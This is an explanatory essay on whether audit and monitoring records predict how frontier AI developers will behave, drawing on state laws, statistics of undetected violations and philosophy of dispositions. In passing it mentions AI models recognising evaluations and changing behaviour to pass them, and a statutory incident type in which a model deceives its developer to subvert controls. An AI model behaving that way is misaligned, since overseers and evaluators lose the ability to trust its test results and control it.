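# Whether Audit and Monitoring Records Predict the Future Conduct of AI Developers

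## What records exist on AI developers, and what people infer from them

A compliance record is a collection of findings about whether an organisation met its rules or promises. The findings come from audits, inspections, monitoring and the organisation's own reports. Banks and airlines have had such records for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have only recent and limited records, though new US state laws will soon add to them. Regulators, customers and the public use these records to find out whether a company kept to its rules and to decide how far to trust it in future.

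Suppose a developer has passed its audits for two years. A regulator with few inspectors may want to visit it less often, and the developer may want permission to use a more capable system than the one the auditors saw. Both steps assume that the developer's conduct in the audited years predicts its later conduct. That may be true, since companies have procedures and habits that outlast any one audit, but the developer may also have behaved well only because it knew the auditors were coming.

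### The kinds of record

An audit is an examination of work against a stated standard, at a given time, by a party not responsible for that work. AI companies already undergo audits of their information security. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose certificates under ISO standards and SOC 2, which are common benchmarks for how a firm protects its data (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for the field, defines an audit more strictly, as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Such an audit also covers how the company uses its models internally and makes safety decisions.

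Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of conduct as it happens. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an early attempt at this, a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access inside Anthropic.

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Gomez and colleagues report that by late 2025, new models had crossed thresholds related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers had responded with the stronger protections their frameworks prescribed.

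On its own, a framework is a promise about future conduct that only the company checks. It becomes a supervised commitment when an outside party has the task of checking, for a set period, whether the company keeps it. Illinois will create such commitments when its law begins to require yearly independent audits. A developer's compliance record there will then consist of its audit findings, incident reports, published documents and any penalties.

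### The developer's conduct and the model's behaviour

Most published evidence about AI safety concerns models. An evaluator gives a model questions or tasks to see, for example, whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it lies. The results describe the model's behaviour, not the developer's conduct, which includes what the company decided after seeing them, what it disclosed, how well it contained the model during testing, and whether it kept its promises. A company can act well even when its model behaves badly, by finding the fault, reporting it and delaying the release. Another might release a harmless model after skipping every test it had promised to run.

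Gomez and colleagues divide audits in a similar way. Model-level audits cover the model's capabilities and safeguards. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as logging, access restrictions, protection of its weights (its learned numerical parameters) and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who may authorise a release, how warnings reach the board and who can override a safety decision. Evidence about developers' conduct comes mainly from the system and governance levels.

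Findings at the three levels also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues rate the decay of assurance as high for models, because architectures and ways of getting round safeguards change quickly, medium for systems, and low for governance, because structures change infrequently. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, a finding about how a company makes release decisions should be a better guide to what to expect next year than a test of a model that the company will soon replace. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days.

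A single event can be evidence about both a model's behaviour and its developer's conduct. Under New York's statute, one type of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception is model behaviour, while the developer's conduct includes whether it noticed the deception and told the state in time. Evaluation reports can also contain both kinds of evidence. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The missing day is evidence about OpenAI's conduct, in addition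 to the evidence about Astra in SecureBio's test results.

Evaluators worry that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A similar worry about companies is older, and the evidence on it comes from inspectors, courts and regulators in other industries.

### Who produces the records

AI companies write most of the records about themselves. They usually publish a "system card" with a new model. This report includes test results, but NPR found that it can contain little detail about how the company reached them.

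Outside evaluators add their own reports. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for offensive cyber skills. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance reached company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, so the independent record covered models better than company conduct. Evaluators also work on the companies' terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR takes no payment from the companies apart from access to unreleased models and free computing power, but it has disclosed that these give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

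The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from leading developers. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened a research centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. Regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services collect incident reports and risk summaries. Research and advocacy groups publish scorecards that grade developers side by side, largely from public documents, so any gaps in those documents affect the grades.

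### What the laws and pledges require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier" developers. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its audit duty.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent compliance audit | Maximum civil penalty |
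|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's law came first; Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The legal archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of third-party assessors, and risks from the company's internal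 use of its own models. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results, and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal-use risks, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

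When a law requires a company to comply with its own promise, the promise becomes a legal duty, but the company still chooses what to promise. Two developers may set very different thresholds for action, and both can comply in full. Records that show no violation, whether because none occurred or because nobody found one, may therefore reflect quite different levels of caution.

Since Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has closely followed California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the official text, adds a shorter reporting deadline and a duty to register to California's requirements, and it lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration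 portal on 10 November. A week later, the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Both statutes leave wide gaps in what outsiders can learn. Three of the four types of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. A theft of model weights that injures no one does not count on its own, so a developer could have several serious security failures and no incident to report. The incident reports and internal-use summaries that the states receive are exempt from public-records law. The totals that California will publish from 2027 and New York from 2028 will be anonymised, so customers will have no official way to find out how many incidents a particular company reported.

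Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the law's main advance on the other two states. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditors' access and on the reporting, retention and publication of results. Because the audits concern compliance, they will be the first legally required outside evidence in the United States about the conduct of frontier developers. None existed as of December 2026 because the requirement had not yet taken effect.

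The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds the developers that sign it. According to Gomez and colleagues, its Commitment 8 requires them to assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to have the results reported to their board or an equivalent body. They may assign the assessment to their own staff. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR.

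The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to the wording quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies undertake to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check whether the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor.

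On 3 December officials and companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by then too. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company hired an auditor on time, but the quality of the audit will be much harder to judge.

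Congress has not passed a comprehensive law that would replace the state duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws and to add audit requirements where AI systems help build new models.

### Decisions that rest on the records

New York's statute already allows for lighter supervision. A large developer may ask to file its risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months, and the state office may agree if the schedule is reasonable. The Act does not require a clean record for this, but a developer with two years of punctual filings would have an obvious argument for approval.

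Licensing would give past conduct more weight. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. This resembles a licence, but the items the statute lists are names, addresses, owners and contact persons. A state that wanted to refuse renewal to companies with poor records, or grant longer terms to those with good ones, would need some reason to think that a company's record predicts its conduct over the next term.

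Buyers and insurers also have to predict a developer's conduct, but with less information. A hospital that signs a three-year contract for an AI system depends on how the developer will handle faults and disclosures during that time. An insurer that covers the developer's liability has to set the premium before the policy period starts. Unless the developer agrees to share its files, both must rely on the public part of the record.

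Outside evidence is weakest for the decision to use a stronger system internally. Companies can use a new model for their own research and coding before anyone outside has access to it. California and New York require the developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before extensive internal use, but the developer makes the decision. Gomez and colleagues found that existing outside assurance largely did not cover risks from internal use before release. A board that approves such use because earlier models caused no trouble is relying on the company's past care with weaker systems, which it knows about mostly from the company itself.

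All these decisions require a forecast, whereas the laws mainly use records to judge past conduct. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer did what its framework required during the period under review. The auditor may miss something, or the company may hide it, but the developer has already either complied or not. Penalizing a proven violation doesn't require predicting what the developer will do next.

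A forecast also assumes that the company is likely to act the same way under next year's pressures and when nobody is checking, and that its promise will stay the same. In New York, a developer may materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore follow a strict framework for two years, then adopt a looser one and follow that too. Its record would stay clean even though it was taking fewer precautions. A regulator who wants to cut inspections for companies with clean records needs to know how often such companies later broke their rules, and whether they did so less often than other companies.

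## What it means for a record to predict conduct

A compliance record has predictive validity to the extent that it forecasts an outcome measured later and separately. To test this, a researcher takes organisations' records as they stood on a certain date and checks whether those with worse records later failed more often. The information about failures has to come from a different source than the record. If an inspector's grade for a company in March is compared with the same inspector's opinion in December, the two will agree partly because one person formed both.

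Psychologists developed these methods for exams and hiring tests. According to Simply Psychology's *Predictive Validity*, the profession's standards call for documented evidence of validity for tests used in real decisions. The yearly audits in Illinois have not begun, so no such evidence can exist for them yet.

### Accuracy, agreement and deterrence

An accurate audit of past conduct can still be a poor predictor of future conduct. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a developer ran every test its safety framework required in 2027. In January 2028 the developer replaces its safety team and shortens its release schedule. The finding is still true, but it is now weak evidence of what the company will do. Conversely, an inspector may misjudge last year's events but forecast next year's trouble rather well after noticing that the managers cannot find their own logs.

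Reliability is the degree to which two auditors who examine the same company reach the same finding. Auditors can agree perfectly even if their findings don't predict later conduct, for instance if they all just check which documents exist. But disagreement between auditors limits prediction, because in standard test theory the correlation between a score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two auditors' grades for the same companies correlate at 0.5, one auditor's grades can correlate with later failures at no more than about 0.7.

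Audits may also change the conduct they examine. Measuring that effect requires comparing audited companies with similar unaudited ones, whereas measuring predictive validity requires comparing the later conduct of audited companies that had good results with that of audited companies that had bad ones. A regulator might find that audits halve violations across an industry but that their results don't predict which companies will violate next. It would then have good reason to keep auditing, but no reason to audit companies with clean records less often.

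### A thousand plants

How much a finding should change a forecast depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. The base rate is the share of all organisations that will fail. Sensitivity is the share of those failures that inspectors flag beforehand, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound organisations that they flag.

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 plants, 50 (5%) will fail seriously next year. Inspectors flag 60% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950.

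| Inspection result | Will fail | Will not fail | All plants | Share that will fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 | about 14% |
| Clean | 20 | 760 | 780 | about 2.6% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The inspections predict failure, since a flagged plant is about five times as likely to fail as a clean one. Even so, 86% of the flagged plants will not fail, because sound plants are so numerous that false alarms far outnumber true ones. A clean record roughly halves a plant's risk, from 5% to 2.6%. But 20 of the 50 failures will still happen at clean plants, and a regulator that stopped visiting clean plants would not visit any of those 20.

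The share of correct forecasts is a poor way to judge these inspectors. They are right about 790 plants, counting the 30 failures they flagged and the 760 clean plants that stay sound. Someone who inspected nothing and forecast that no plant would fail would be right about 950.

A clean record also means different things in industries with different failure rates, even if the inspectors are equally good. If 30% of the plants were going to fail, a clean plant would still have an 18% chance of failing. If only 0.5% were going to fail, a clean plant would have a 0.25% chance and a flagged plant a 1.5% chance. Nobody knows the base rate of serious failure among AI developers, so anyone who calls a developer "low risk" because its record is clean is assuming a base rate, perhaps without noticing.

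Chinese environmental inspectors found violations in only 6% of their 633,000 inspections in 2017, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *94% of China's Pollution Inspections Find No Violation*. The article describes a model that Chris Lo, Christopher Tang and Yi Zhou built to help inspectors choose targets better. The model used public information about listed manufacturers between 2004 and 2012, including their age, assets, state ownership and past environmental incidents. The researchers used it to rank 1,216 firms by their risk of a violation in 2013, then compared the ranking with the 100 firms whose violations became public that year.

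Auditing less than a third of the firms, starting from the top of the ranking, would have caught 80 of the 100 violators. The other 20 were among the 800 or more unaudited firms, a violation rate of about 2.5%, much as in the invented example. The model's highest risk estimates were less reliable. It gave 13 firms a risk above 90%, but only seven had a known violation in 2013. The other six may have complied, or may have polluted without anyone exposing them.

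### What makes validity hard to measure

Real regulators, unlike those in the invented example, often never learn which plants failed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. These companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched them for the next scandal. The study counted only misconduct that began before this scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred it.

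The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, and eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for 1998 to 2000 support this. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at the former clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that there was three times as much detected fraud at the former Andersen clients as at other companies.

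The best estimate is therefore that about a third of frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). If the scrutiny missed some fraud, the true share is lower. The figure varies with the kind of misconduct, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and no judge ruled on their intent.

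Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If a third of those frauds come to light, about 7% of the companies with clean records are committing fraud too, so a clean record lowers the estimated risk of fraud by only about three percentage points.

Undetected violations also distort any test of how well a record predicts. Suppose people learn of only a third of the failures in the 1,000-plant example, at flagged and clean plants alike. Flagged plants still appear five times as risky as clean ones, but both risks look a third of their true size. If the regulator instead watches flagged plants so closely that it learns of every failure there, but only a third of the failures elsewhere, flagged plants would appear 16 times as risky. The inspections would then seem to predict failures far better than they do.

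Regulators often watch suspected offenders more closely. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) reports interviews with twelve inspectors who enforced water pollution permits in two US states. Only about half of industrial facilities were inspected in any given year. The inspectors said that they were more likely to visit large facilities with a history of noncompliance, and that they typically did not record why they chose a facility. A researcher who finds more violations at past offenders may therefore be unable to tell whether those plants behave worse or are only inspected more often. Monthly self-reports reduce this problem because plants have to measure their discharges whether or not an inspector comes, but the reports depend on the plants' honesty.

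Selective inspection can also make inspections look more effective than they are. Simpson and colleagues followed initially 67 pulp and paper, steel, and oil companies from 1995 to 2000. Companies that were inspected more often had lower violation rates, as one would expect if inspections worked. However, inspectors went more often to companies with many facilities, and those companies had lower rates anyway. Once the researchers accounted for the number of facilities, the association between inspections and violation rates disappeared.

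Inspectors choose their targets differently in different places, so a researcher has to know how they chose before drawing conclusions from what they found. *Determinants of Facility Level Environmental Inspections* (Pitois, 2012) studied water inspections in Illinois, where seven local jurisdictions make the daily decisions. Most inspections there were "memoryless", meaning the chance of a visit did not depend on how long ago the last one had been. Travel time and type of industry affected how often inspectors came, but past violations had little effect. A comparison between past offenders and other plants would therefore probably be fairer in Illinois than in the states where Simpson and colleagues held their interviews.

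When a regulator acts on a bad record, it may prevent the failure that the record predicted. Pitois cites a 2004 study by Eckert in which past warnings made inspections more likely and deterred later violations. In the 1,000-plant example, suppose the regulator sends engineers to all 220 flagged plants and prevents 25 of the 30 failures there. Only five flagged plants then fail, or 2.3%, slightly below the rate among the clean plants. The inspectors identified the risky plants as well as before, but anyone who compares the two groups a year later will conclude that the flags were useless.

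The size of this effect is uncertain. Laplante and Rilstone, whose 1996 study Pitois also reviews, found that inspections and the threat of them reduced pollution. Simpson and colleagues concluded that inspections and sanctions had little influence on later violations, even though a company's violations in one quarter predicted its violations in the next. They suggest that they may have missed effects at individual plants because they studied whole companies.

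Supervision also affects how long a clean record stays informative. Harrington's 1988 model, which Pitois summarises, describes a regulator that sorts firms into two groups by past performance and inspects the worse group more often. Firms in the better group have less incentive to comply, because the regulator is less likely to detect a violation. A clean record could therefore lead to worse conduct by reducing inspections. If New York let a developer that files on time report less often, the state would be running a mild version of this scheme.

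Official records are also often incomplete. *Clean Water Act* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the data that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to track water pollution. Nearly 11,000 facilities significantly exceeded their permit limits in 2018, and the EPA wanted to halve serious noncompliance by the end of the 2022 fiscal year. But the data it received from states and facilities had gaps and errors. The EPA estimated that about 70% of facilities had sufficiently complete data, and it had no plan to assess the data's overall accuracy, according to a passage of the report in EHS Daily Advisor (2021).

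Inspectors settle many problems with advice or practical help. Simpson and colleagues found that only part of this work entered official records, and an even smaller part reached the federal database they used for their analysis.

A missing entry is easy to mistake for a clean one. If 30% of the flags in the 1,000-plant example never reached the database, 66 flagged plants would count as clean, and the failure rate among plants counted as clean would rise from 2.6% to 3.4%. The error would be larger if badly run plants were also the worst at filing reports. For AI developers, the law creates some of the gaps. California and New York will publish only anonymous totals, so outside researchers will be unable to match a developer's reported incidents with its earlier audits.

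### What twenty clean audits can show

Even a complete and accurate record may be too short to support a forecast. Suppose auditors have examined AI developers 20 times and found no serious failure. If the audits are independent and each has the same probability *p* of finding one, the chance of 20 clean audits is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 14%, so the record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14% per audit.

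Twenty clean audits cannot rule out a rate as high as 14%, though the true rate may well be much lower. At a rate of 3.4%, for example, there would be an even chance that all 20 audits were clean.

Surgeons have the same difficulty with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula. After *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is greater than 30. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take 300 clean audits, or 60 years for five developers each audited once a year, as Illinois will require.

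These limits apply to the failures that auditors find, and auditors may miss some. If each audit has a 60% chance of detecting a serious failure, the true rate could be as high as 23% after 20 clean audits.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, argues that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later predictions and decisions. For example, a regulator that ranked companies by their upper limits would rank a newcomer with five clean audits, whose limit is 45%, as riskier than a company known from long experience to fail one audit in five. The regulator might then send its inspectors to the safer company.

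The paper recommends a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the audits) and updates it with the audit results. When the audits have found no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Even "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, can give different estimates. After 20 clean audits, the expected failure rate is 4.5% with a uniform prior and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. The paper therefore favours a prior that uses all the available information. For AI developers, much of that information would have to come from other industries, and people will disagree about which industries are similar enough.

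Audit results from a handful of AI companies are probably not independent. Repeated audits of one developer cover many of the same managers and procedures, and the same auditor may carry them out. A method that cannot detect a certain fault in 2027 will probably miss it in 2028 too. If the 20 audits consisted of five at each of four companies, and each company's five results always matched, there would in effect be only four observations, and the upper limit would rise from 14% to 53%. The companies also affect one another, since a rival's release can put several developers under pressure to shorten their testing at the same time.

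The assumption of equal risk is no easier to defend. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, a developer makes about three major releases between yearly audits. Each new model may be capable of more harm than the last, and the developer may also have changed its safety framework. If the risks differ but the audits are independent, the 14% limit still holds for the average risk across the 20 audits, but not for the risk at the twenty-first, which may concern a much more capable model.

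There are also too few companies to estimate the sensitivity of the audits with any precision. If one of six developers fails seriously, the estimate will be 100% if the auditors had flagged that company and zero if they had not.

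## Disposition and responsiveness to monitoring

Counting past failures gives a weak forecast because there are only a handful of companies to study. A regulator may learn more by asking why a developer complied. A developer that tests its models because its managers think testing prevents harm will probably keep testing after the auditors leave, while one that tests because auditors are coming may stop.

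### What a disposition is

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way across circumstances, including those nobody observes. Philosophers often use the example of a glass, which is disposed to break when someone strikes it. It has this disposition even if it sits safely in a cupboard for fifty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions.

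On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do *M* in condition *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* occurred. For a developer, *C* might be the discovery of a serious safety failure, and *M* might be reporting it to the state. A developer that has never had such a failure may still be disposed to hide one, and its clean record would not show this.

Responsiveness to monitoring has the same form. Here *C* is the company's expectation that others would detect and penalize a violation, and *M* is compliance. Because the response depends on what the company expects, a responsive developer will comply if it believes, even wrongly, that a regulator reads its logs, and a secret inspection that it doesn't suspect will have no effect on its conduct.

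Responsiveness to monitoring is itself a disposition, and it can last as long as any other. An opportunistic developer, which breaks rules only when it benefits from doing so, may follow that policy for thirty years. A committed developer complies whether or not anyone is watching, so the two differ only in what they would do if they expected to get away with a violation.

### How monitoring disguises a disposition

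The simple definition can fail when something interferes with a disposition. In an example from the philosopher Mark Johnston, someone wraps a fragile glass in packing material. The glass is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing "masks" its disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* explains that an antidote can mask a poison in the same way. The poison is disposed to kill, but it won't kill someone who takes the antidote in time.

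An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, although it isn't fragile. The man's intervention makes it "mimic" a fragile dish.

Monitoring can both mask a company's disposition and mimic a different one. Suppose a developer tends to skip tests when a release date is close, but an auditor in the building prevents this. This masks the tendency, and the complete set of test results mimics that of a committed developer, so someone who reads the results cannot tell which kind of developer produced them.

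C. B. Martin posed an older puzzle about a device he called an electro-fink, which is attached to a dead wire. When the device senses that a conductor is about to touch the wire, it makes the wire live. Anyone who tests the wire therefore finds a current, even though the wire is dead whenever nobody is testing it.

A company could behave like this wire without deceiving anyone. It might move its best safety engineers onto testing before each yearly audit, then move them back to product work in January. The auditor would correctly find that the testing was careful, but this finding would not help predict testing during the rest of the year, because the company was careful only because an audit was coming. An unannounced visit in March would give a better picture, provided the company had no time to move the engineers back to testing.

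Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the problem with the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the definition but say a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck. Lewis instead tied dispositions to an object's intrinsic properties, which an exact copy would share wherever it was. To apply this idea to a developer, we can compare the company with a copy that has the same staff, procedures and finances but operates in a country with no inspectors. If the copy cut corners, the original's good conduct depended on its surroundings.

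Under both approaches, conclusions drawn from a compliance record should state the conditions they apply to. Two years of audited conduct directly support the claim that a developer complies when it expects an audit within a year. The claim that it complies when it expects no audit needs further evidence, such as its conduct when it had no reason to think anyone would check.

Companies are rarely wholly committed or wholly opportunistic. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition of disposition that allows for degrees, under which an object is disposed to do *M* when *C* occurs if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of those situations. A developer's responsiveness to monitoring would then be the difference between how often it complies when it expects detection and how often it complies when it doesn't. Counting the situations is difficult because someone has to decide whether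 a late filing should weigh as much as an untested release.

### Whether a company can have a disposition

A glass is one object, whereas a company consists of people who may disagree and who come and go. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can still have its own intentions, because its internal decision structure, which sets out the offices and who answers to whom, turns what employees do into something the corporation does. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, also defend the view that corporate agents exist over and above their individual members. They see nothing mysterious in this, and they base their account partly on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' judgements.

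The way a board combines its directors' judgements can change its decision. In an invented example, three directors must decide whether to release a model. Company policy allows a release only if the tests are complete and the safeguards are adequate. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the tests are complete but the safeguards are inadequate, and Carla thinks the reverse. If they vote on the release itself, Ben and Carla defeat it. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two to one, and the company releases a model that most of its directors think it should hold back. A forecast based only on the directors' opinions could therefore be wrong, because the outcome also depends on which question they vote on.

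Critics of French reply that a company's formal structure often differs from the way its people make decisions. They also hold that only beings with minds can intend anything, so responsibility rests with individuals. On this view, a company's "character" is just shorthand for its current incentives, procedures and staff, so a good record reflects an arrangement that may no longer exist next year.

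The critics' point doesn't show that companies lack dispositions. A glass is still fragile even though its fragility depends on its molecular structure. Likewise, a developer may be disposed to report its failures because of a bonus scheme, a reporting procedure and six engineers who insist on it. But the critics are right that such things can change much faster than the structure of a glass. If the engineers resign and a new chief executive drops the bonus scheme, the disposition may disappear. An auditor who wants to help with a forecast should therefore find out what the company's compliance depends on, as well as whether it complied.

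### Four sources of compliance

Suppose a developer completes every test its safety framework promises. Its managers may be convinced that the tests prevent harm, or they may fear what a regulator would do if they skipped one. Staff may also run the tests out of habit and procedure, because the release software requires a results file and nobody has questioned this for years. Or the developer may have no opportunity to skip the tests, because an outside laboratory runs them. The test results could be the same in all four cases.

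The difference appears when a company expects a lower chance of detection or milder consequences, because fear then deters it less. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would not by itself deter a company from a shortcut worth $2 million, even if detection were certain. The prospect of losing customers, staff or a government's goodwill may deter it more.

Habits and procedures can outlast the monitoring that led to them. They are less useful in situations the procedures do not cover, and a manager in a hurry may be able to override them. Conviction is more useful in new situations, because people who understand the purpose of a test can work out what to do when no rule applies. However, it can disappear when those people leave or lose an argument with someone more senior.

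A clean record supports the weakest forecast when it reflects only a lack of opportunity. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, recalls David Hume's account of small societies without government, where a man has little reason to steal his neighbour's hut or bow because he already has his own. His not stealing them is weak evidence of what he would do if he wanted something he lacked. Similarly, a developer that has never had a model capable of serious harm has never had to choose between a profitable release and a safe one.

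People and companies usually have several reasons to comply at once. Hardin observes that in a small, close society people may cooperate both because they feel they should and because their neighbours would punish them if they didn't. Either reason might be enough. Similarly, a company that complies while inspectors are present isn't necessarily complying because of them. If a developer goes on complying after an inspection programme ends, one of its other reasons must have been sufficient, but observers won't know which.

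### Trust based on self-interest

Russell Hardin, a political theorist, held that the other party's self-interest can be enough for trust, even without good motives. In his 2002 book, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he wrote that one person trusts another because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The trusted person values the relationship and wants it to continue, so they have their own reasons to take the other's interests into account. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest". It gives the trusted person a strong interest in keeping faith but does not guarantee that they will. He accepts that people sometimes trust on the basis of moral commitment or character, but considers this much less common.

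A hospital might trust a developer because the developer wants the next contract and so has a reason to fix faults that matter to the hospital. Nobody has to watch the developer constantly, as long as it values the relationship more than what it could gain by cheating and thinks that cheating might be discovered. Economists study this kind of incentive with models of reputation.

Lawrence Becker objected that trust of this kind is only knowledge of the other party and power over it. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, replies that this oversimplifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises a further objection, about motive. It describes an employer who treats his female employees well only because he wants to keep them near him as objects of his sexual daydreams. He serves the interests he must serve to keep them, but ignores their interest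 in not being objectified, which they don't know he is violating. Hardin's account would count him as trustworthy, but *Trust* argues that he is merely reliable.

A regulator may be content with reliability, since its job is to see that the tests take place, not to judge the developer's motives. But the employer's reliability also has a practical limit, because he respects the interests whose violation would lose him the relationship and neglects the one his employees cannot see him neglecting. Similarly, a developer that values its good standing with a regulator has much more reason to be careful about what the regulator can see than about what it can't.

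Hardin also points out that even in a continuing relationship, people do not trust each other with very large sums. Few would sell a house for twenty years of monthly payments if no court would enforce the contract. Self-interest is therefore probably a good enough basis for relying on a developer to file its reports on time, when cheating would gain it little and others would soon notice, but it is a poor basis for expecting the developer to hold back a model on which its survival depends.

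### Three companies that are hard to classify

A company may ask outsiders to monitor it because its managers believe in careful testing now but expect their resolve to weaken when a rival releases a better model. The request is evidence of commitment, especially if the managers give the monitor powers that they cannot later take back. An opportunistic developer might also invite monitors for the good publicity, but it would have reason to keep the right to send them away. Because managers who asked for monitoring to protect their resolve expect to behave worse without it, a regulator that rewarded their company's clean record with fewer inspections would remove the support they had asked for.

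Another company may mean well but lack skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both competence and willingness as conditions of trustworthiness. Suppose a developer sincerely tries to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, but its staff do not know how to get past a model's refusals, so they miss what it can do. The developer will make the same mistake with or without an auditor present, so it will look like a committed developer in a comparison of watched and unwatched conduct. Higher fines will not help much, but better-trained staff might. An auditor who finds a violation should therefore check whether the company could have complied before concluding that it didn't want to.

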